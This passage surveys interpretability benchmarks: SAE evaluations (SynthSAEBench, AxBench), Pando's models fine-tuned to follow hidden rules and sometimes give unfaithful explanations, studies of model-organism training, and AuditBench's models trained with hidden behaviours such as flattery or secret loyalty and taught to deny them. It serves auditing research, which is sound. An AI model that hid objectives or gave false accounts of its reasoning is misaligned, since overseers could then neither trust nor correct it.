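The overlaps in SynthSAEBench are much smaller, but there are far more of them to exploit. To test their effect, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, since fewer dimensions force more overlap. With more overlap, the other designs reconstructed less of the variance. Matching Pursuit reconstructed more, but its MCC and F1 scores fell. On a language model, a researcher would have seen only the better reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit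 fits the noise from overlapping directions. They did not trace this in individual samples, but it is hard to see what else would improve the reconstruction while worsening the features.

Among the SAE designs, Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 score, about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples averaged 0.974, so the activations clearly contained the information needed to detect the features. The classifiers had an advantage, though, because their labels specified which features to detect.

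### Is it a lower bound?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. SAEs are designed for models that store features as directions, and the benchmark satisfies this assumption by construction. They argue that an SAE design that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real language model.

This holds only if the artificial data is easier than real data in every way that matters. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, or how much they overlap and correlate, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess these settings. If real features overlap less, an SAE could fail on the artificial data and still work on a language model. The SAEs also have only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this deliberately because they expect real SAEs to be too small as well, but it encourages an SAE to blend several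 features into one latent.

SynthSAEBench reproduces patterns already seen in language models, including the success of Matryoshka SAEs on SAEBench, and the paper presents this as evidence that its results transfer. This evidence has weakened since the paper appeared in February 2026. Three months later, Chanin rejected SCR and TPP, two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs won, partly because of tests on SynthSAEBench data.

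SynthSAEBench scores could be misleading if language models do not store all features as directions. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as seven points on a circle. No single direction would stand for "day of the week", so MCC would have nothing to match a latent with. An SAE design that handled circles well might do poorly on SynthSAEBench and well on the model, and the lower-bound argument would lead researchers to reject it wrongly. A high score would not establish much either, because the synthetic data would be unlike the model's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features but expect scoring them to be difficult.

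SynthSAEBench also concludes that the bottleneck is the SAEs, not the assumption about directions. Its results show that SAEs fail even when the assumption is true, but they don't rule out that the assumption is false for language models and causes further failures there.

### AxBench: SAEs against simple baselines

Comparing SAEs only with each other doesn't show whether an SAE is the best tool for a task. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with simpler methods on detecting a concept in text and steering a model towards it.

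They took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote responses that included it, and they collected others that did not. The test set also has harder negatives, in which a related word appears in a different sense. Detection scores are areas under the ROC curve, where random guessing scores 0.5.

For steering, each method modifies the model while it answers ordinary instructions. A language model then gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so an answer that mentions the concept constantly but ignores the instruction gets 0.

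One of the simplest baselines, difference in means, averages the activations for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it:

$$w = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha w$$

The scalar $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Steering with an SAE works the same way, except that $w$ is the decoder direction of the latent with the matching label. The table gives averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, learns one direction for both tasks.

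| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Asking the model to include the concept worked better than every other steering method tested. SAEs did worse than difference in means on both tasks, even though difference in means needs only 144 labelled examples per concept.

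Much of the SAEs' poor detection came from the latents' labels. When the team used the labelled examples to choose a latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels come from automated interpretation, tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. But 0.917 is hardly better than the score from counting words, which needs no access to the model. Many concepts can evidently be recognised from the vocabulary of the generated texts, so the detection test is easy and provides little evidence of how well the best methods would do on subtler concepts.

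Choosing a better latent for detection did not improve steering. The linear classifier is a clearer example, with one of the best detection scores and one of the worst steering scores. A direction that is good for detecting a concept is often not the right one for making the model produce it. Even reliable scores from sparse probing and sae-probes are therefore limited evidence of how useful an SAE will be for controlling a model.

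*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which calls itself a partial rebuttal, reports that SAEs can steer almost as well as LoRA on AxBench if a supervised procedure selects and labels the latents. If so, the original scores understated what the latents can do. However, LoRA scored well below prompting in the original results, and requiring supervision gives up part of the appeal of SAEs, which find features without anyone specifying them in advance.

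## Pando: language models trained to follow hidden decision rules

No method in MIB found a carried digit inside Gemma, but it was unclear whether the methods had missed it or Gemma adds in some other way. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by training a model to follow a rule they have chosen. XAI-Units trained a language model to respond to a single trigger word, and Adebayo's team trained image classifiers to rely on backgrounds. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 language models to follow whole decision rules and tested whether interpretability tools help an agent predict the models' decisions.

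### How Pando plants a rule

Each model is a copy of Gemma-2-2B-instruct that answers one kind of yes/no question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a safety policy. Every prompt gives ten named fields. Five have two possible values, such as a car's condition (new or used), and five are numbers, such as its price.

The hidden rule is a decision tree, which checks one field after another and ends in a yes or a no. The team drew a new random tree for every model. A tree of depth $d$, between 1 and 4, checks the same $d$ fields on every path. They split numeric fields near the median and chose the endings so that 40% to 60% of the answers would be yes. They then fine-tuned each model on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 different phrasings, and kept it only if it followed the rule in more than 95% of validation cases.

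They also controlled how the models explain their answers. In the faithful condition, the training answers give the true reason, such as "yes, because" followed by the fields that decided the case. In the unfaithful condition, the yes or no still follows the planted tree, but the reason comes from a second tree with entirely different fields. In the third condition, the training answers contain no reasons. There are 20 models for each combination of depth, question and condition.

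The conditions matter because some models will state their rule when prompted. A tool that uncovers such a model's rule may look impressive while adding nothing to what researchers could learn by asking the model. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder.

### A rule with two fields

Suppose a model's tree checks a car's condition and then its drivetrain. It outputs yes for used cars with front-wheel drive and new cars with all-wheel drive, and no for the rest. Each of the four combinations covers a quarter of the cars.

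An agent, GPT-5.1, gets ten random cars with the model's decisions, and sometimes the output of one interpretability tool for the same cars. It writes down the rule it infers, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other cars. The score is the share of the model's decisions on those 90 cars that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly. If GPT-5.1 writes "yes if the car is used", the expected score is 50%, no better than guessing. "Yes if the car is used and has front-wheel drive" is wrong only for new cars with all-wheel drive, so it scores about 75%.

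A second score, field F1, ignores how the fields combine. It uses the precision $P$, which is the share of the named fields that are in the true rule, and the recall $R$, which is the share of the true rule's fields that the agent named:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The first guess has $P = 1$ and $R = \tfrac12$, so its field F1 is 0.67. The second includes both fields, so its field F1 is 1, even though its predictions are wrong for a quarter of the cars.

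Pando compares every tool with a baseline agent that sees only the ten inputs and decisions. If an agent with a tool scores 75% and the baseline scores 50%, the tool has added 25 points. If the baseline also scores 75%, the tool has added nothing, even if its output looks sensible.

### How much inputs and outputs reveal

Ten decisions can be enough to identify a simple rule. An irrelevant field with two values matches ten random decisions perfectly in only one of 512 cases, so few false rules fit all ten. The baseline agent scored 94.4% on trees of depth one, which left little room for the tools to improve the score. Its accuracy fell to 83.9% at depth two, 64.5% at depth three and 57.2% at depth four.

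Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, had already measured how well agents can describe planted functions from inputs and outputs. The benchmark has more than 2,000 functions on numbers, strings and words. One returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. The agent chooses the inputs and writes a description, sometimes with code. The best agent failed on 48% of the functions. Agents tended to describe a function's general behaviour and miss local exceptions.

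FIND's code test can also overlook such exceptions. It accepts an agent's code if the mean squared error, divided by the mean square of the true function, is below 0.1. If the true function returns $x$ for inputs from −128 to 128, except between 40 and 60, where it returns 0, then code that always returns $x$ has an error of 0.04 and passes. FIND partly makes up for this by having the agent report the altered interval separately. But the agent can't see inside any of the functions, so FIND tests the agent's reasoning and doesn't show whether looking inside a model would help.

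Zhong and colleagues put a limit on that help. Let $D$ be the ten decisions, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. For the best possible predictor, adding $W$ can raise accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ is the information, in nats, that $W$ adds about $Y$ once the rest is known. If the explanation already gives the full rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help. Otherwise the limit is loose, since 0.005 nats would permit a gain of five points. It also doesn't apply to real agents, which can benefit from a tool that merely draws their attention to something they could have worked out from $D$.

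### Results by tool

The plain gradient tool measures how strongly each word affects the gap between the model's scores for yes and no, then adds up the results for each field:

$$s_{\text{field}} = \sum_{t \in \text{field}} \left\lVert \frac{\partial (z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the ordinary gradients with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the network into the words they would produce at the end. Circuit tracing draws a graph of learned features from the input to the answer. For the prefill agent, the team started the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let the model complete it.

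The table gives average accuracy in each condition, followed by field F1 for models trained without explanations. All figures are percentages.

| Agent's extra information | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful | Field F1, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Prefill | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
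| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| Tree voting (no language model) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |

The prefill agent beat every tool when the models explained themselves faithfully, but did worse than the baseline when the explanations were false. RelP and the plain gradient beat the baseline in all three conditions, while the other tools scored close to it or below it. With three decisions instead of ten, RelP's lead over the baseline grew to about 10 points in the conditions without a faithful explanation.

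The gradient methods' lead in accuracy is less impressive given the results of the tree-voting program in the last row. This program generates 200,000 random trees, discards those that conflict with the ten decisions, and takes a vote among the rest. It never uses the model's internals, yet it slightly outscored the plain gradient in two conditions and came within 0.2 points of RelP in the unfaithful condition. It does have an advantage, because it is built to assume, correctly, that the rule is a tree. Still, the ten decisions evidently contain more information than GPT-5.1 extracted from them, so part of the gradient methods' lead may have come from compensating for GPT-5.1's weak reasoning.

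Field F1 is better evidence for the gradient methods. RelP scored about 10 points above tree voting and 17 above the baseline. At depth four, RelP helped agents identify the right fields, but they still couldn't recover the thresholds and combinations. Every agent's accuracy at that depth was around 60% or lower.

### Why most tools struggled

Zhong and colleagues suggest that most tools describe what the model represents, while gradients describe what it uses to decide. To test this, they analyzed each tool's scores for the five two-valued fields in 80 car models. They measured how much of the variation in scores was explained by which field was being scored, and how much more was explained by whether that field was in the planted rule.

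For RelP, which field was being scored explained 3% of the variation in scores, and whether the rule used that field explained another 56%. For the plain gradient, the figures were 5% and 19%. The logit lens showed the opposite pattern, with 47% and 2%. It gave some field names high scores whatever rule the team had planted. For a model that simply approved used cars, one SAE tool listed features for BMWs and vehicle safety among the strongest. Those features make sense when the input describes a BMW, but they don't reveal the rule.

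The evidence is weaker for SAEs than for the logit lens. Pando scored each field by counting the features whose written descriptions mentioned it, and in one version almost no descriptions mentioned any of the car fields. AxBench had already found that poor labels hide much of what SAE features can detect. The SAEs were also trained on the original Gemma, not on the fine-tuned models. The result therefore applies to ready-made SAEs with automatic labels, which many people use, but it doesn't show that the activations lack the information.

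Pando also suits gradients unusually well. Each field appears as a few words in the prompt, so adding up the scores of those words is a natural way to find the fields that matter. A rule about something the prompt doesn't state, such as whether a car is good value, would be harder to match to particular words. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of gradients may not extend to such rules.

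The researchers had Claude Code, an AI programming agent, spend about 25 hours trying 78 variations on the analysis to find out whether better engineering would help. The best one combined RelP with prefilled explanations and a list of candidate rules. It scored 82.7% on car models, compared with 80.7% for RelP alone, a gain within the margin of error. More than 45 attempts, including several with SAEs, brought no improvement.

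### Does failure here predict failure elsewhere?

Zhong and colleagues treat their negative results as a lower bound on the difficulty of real audits. They argue that if a tool can't help with a short rule about named fields, it is unlikely to uncover a hidden objective in a deployed model. As with SynthSAEBench, this assumes that the test is easier than reality in every way that affects the tool. That assumption could be wrong if fine-tuning damages the model, because a tool might then fail on it but work on an undamaged one. Fine-tuning could also leave obvious traces of the training data, which would make a tool's success misleading.

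Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) investigated the damage in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. For 80 of Pando's car models without explanations, they trained new models on the same rules by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to reproduce the right answer. The new models had to reach the same 95% accuracy as the originals.

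The original Pando models kept only 85.7% of Gemma's score on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality. Their reasoning had also changed enough that a language model judging worked solutions to school mathematics problems could tell them from Gemma about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the retrained models, it succeeded between 53% and 58% of the time.

These findings also weaken one of Pando's checks. Zhong's team had mixed general text into the training of some models, partly to preserve the representations that SAEs and circuit tracing depend on, and the tools did no better. But Wang's team examined a few of these mixed models and found that the damage was worse. Those trained with web text lost more than a third of their MT-Bench score, and the judge recognised their reasoning at least 96% of the time. The mixing evidently didn't keep the models close to the original Gemma,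 so the check can't rule out damage as a reason for the tools' failure.

### Running the tools again

Wang and colleagues ran nine of Pando's agents on both sets of models. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. After controlling for tree depth, changes in four measures of model quality explained 25% of the variation in the logit lens's improvement.

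In one example, the model's rule depended mostly on brand and usually rejected BMWs. On six rejected BMWs, brand names appeared among the logit lens's ten strongest words 13 times in the original model and 64 times in the retrained one. GPT-5.1 produced a rule about price alone in four of five runs with the original model, with 56% accuracy. With the retrained model, it included brand in four of five runs and scored 74% to 77%.

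This is a reason to doubt that the logit lens's failure on Pando is typical, but a correlation between improvements doesn't establish that the logit lens now beats the baseline on average. The other tools showed no consistent pattern. For SAE features the relationship was not statistically significant, and for circuit tracing it could disappear when a single model was left out. RelP, if anything, improved less on models whose chat quality had recovered more.

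The agents' scores also varied widely between repeated runs. Five runs of the RelP agent on one model of depth three scored 47%, 57%, 76%, 77% and 87%. If scores varied this much on every model, the difference between two agents' averages over 240 models would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points from chance alone. Most of the gaps between the weaker tools in the results table are too small to rank them.

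### Rules that are simpler than they look

Wang and colleagues found that every language-model agent was more accurate on the original Pando models that scored higher for knowledge and chat quality. At first this seemed to show that more capable models were easier to audit, but the pattern also held for the baseline agent, which sees only ten decisions and can't be affected by how well the model chats.

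The common cause was the simplicity of some rules. In a balanced tree of depth two, two of the four endings must be yes and two must be no. In four of the six possible arrangements, only one field matters (at least approximately, if the branches use different thresholds for a numeric field). For example, if both endings for used cars are yes and both for new cars are no, the drivetrain makes no difference. Of the 20 models with depth-two trees, 10 had rules that a single field reproduced exactly. Simple rules are easier to guess, and training a model to follow them damages it less. When the team controlled for how well one field could predict the decisions, the correlations nearly disappeared.

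Rule complexity could still account for some of the relationship, even in Wang and colleagues' comparison of improvements. They argue that it can't, because each rule stays the same before and after retraining. But models with complicated rules had suffered more damage, so they had more quality to regain, and their rules also left more room for the logit lens to improve.

### Models that differ only in how they were trained

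Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters for model organisms like Pando's. They used seven methods to train models to show each of three behaviours: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour would show it about equally often, and most came within six percentage points of a reference model.

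The interpretability results still varied greatly. Most training methods added the behaviour to a finished model. Models were often harder to interpret when the behaviour was instead mixed into the data for one of the original training stages, which is more realistic. Models that learned the behaviour from another model organism's transcripts were usually much harder still. No ranking of the training methods held across all the behaviours, tools and base models, so success on one kind of model organism is poor evidence of success on another.

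Wang and colleagues found clear traces in the cake models. They subtracted the original model's activations from the organism's on ordinary web text, then translated the difference into words. When the organism was trained on documents stating the false facts, 22% to 25% of the words were about the planted behaviour. For the other training methods, the share was almost zero. A tool that compares the two models would easily detect the planted behaviour in organisms trained on documents, but an auditor with a naturally trained model may have no clean original to compare it with.

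They recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning, and advise against mixing in chat data by default because it changes how the model reasons. They also recommend moving the trained weights part of the way back to the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

In a medical model with a planted bias about patients' age, $q = 0.8$ preserved the bias, while lower values gradually removed it. Models closer to the original are not consistently easier or harder to audit. One tool detected more of a planted racial bias in models with better medical accuracy. Among models with a planted gender bias, those with better chat quality revealed less of it. No simple correction can therefore convert a damaged model's score into the score a healthy model would get.

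### AuditBench: finding a behaviour without knowing where to look

Pando's agents know that they are looking for a rule about ten fields, whereas a real auditor may not know what kind of problem to expect. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four teams investigated a model without being told what was wrong with it, and three found its hidden objective using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. One model is too few to compare tools, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models to audit.

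Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The team trained half the models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and half on documents that describe it. They then trained all the models, by two methods, not to admit the behaviour when asked. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates a model and makes ten guesses at the behaviour, and it succeeds if any guess is right.

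With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which another language model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, raised success to 58.0%. Tools that examine or alter activations did less well. Five of them raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker of the two methods for preventing admissions, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any of the models, and steering models towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%.

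Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools could produce useful evidence without helping the agent. The agent sometimes hardly used the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into the right guess. A low AuditBench score therefore doesn't prove that a tool's output contained no useful evidence. Pando reduces this problem by measuring the tools' scores for each field directly.

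AuditBench's tools also don't all use the same prompts. The best tool can generate new prompts in response to hints from the agent, while the SAE, logit lens and activation-description tools read activations from 50 fixed, general prompts. This difference could explain part of the gap in performance. AuditBench is therefore a reasonable guide to which of these tools an auditor should try first, but a poor measure of how much an auditor can learn from a model's activations. In Pando, every tool works on the same ten inputs. SAEs and the logit lens add little in both benchmarks, but AuditBench didn't include gradient attribution, the only approach that consistently helped in Pando.
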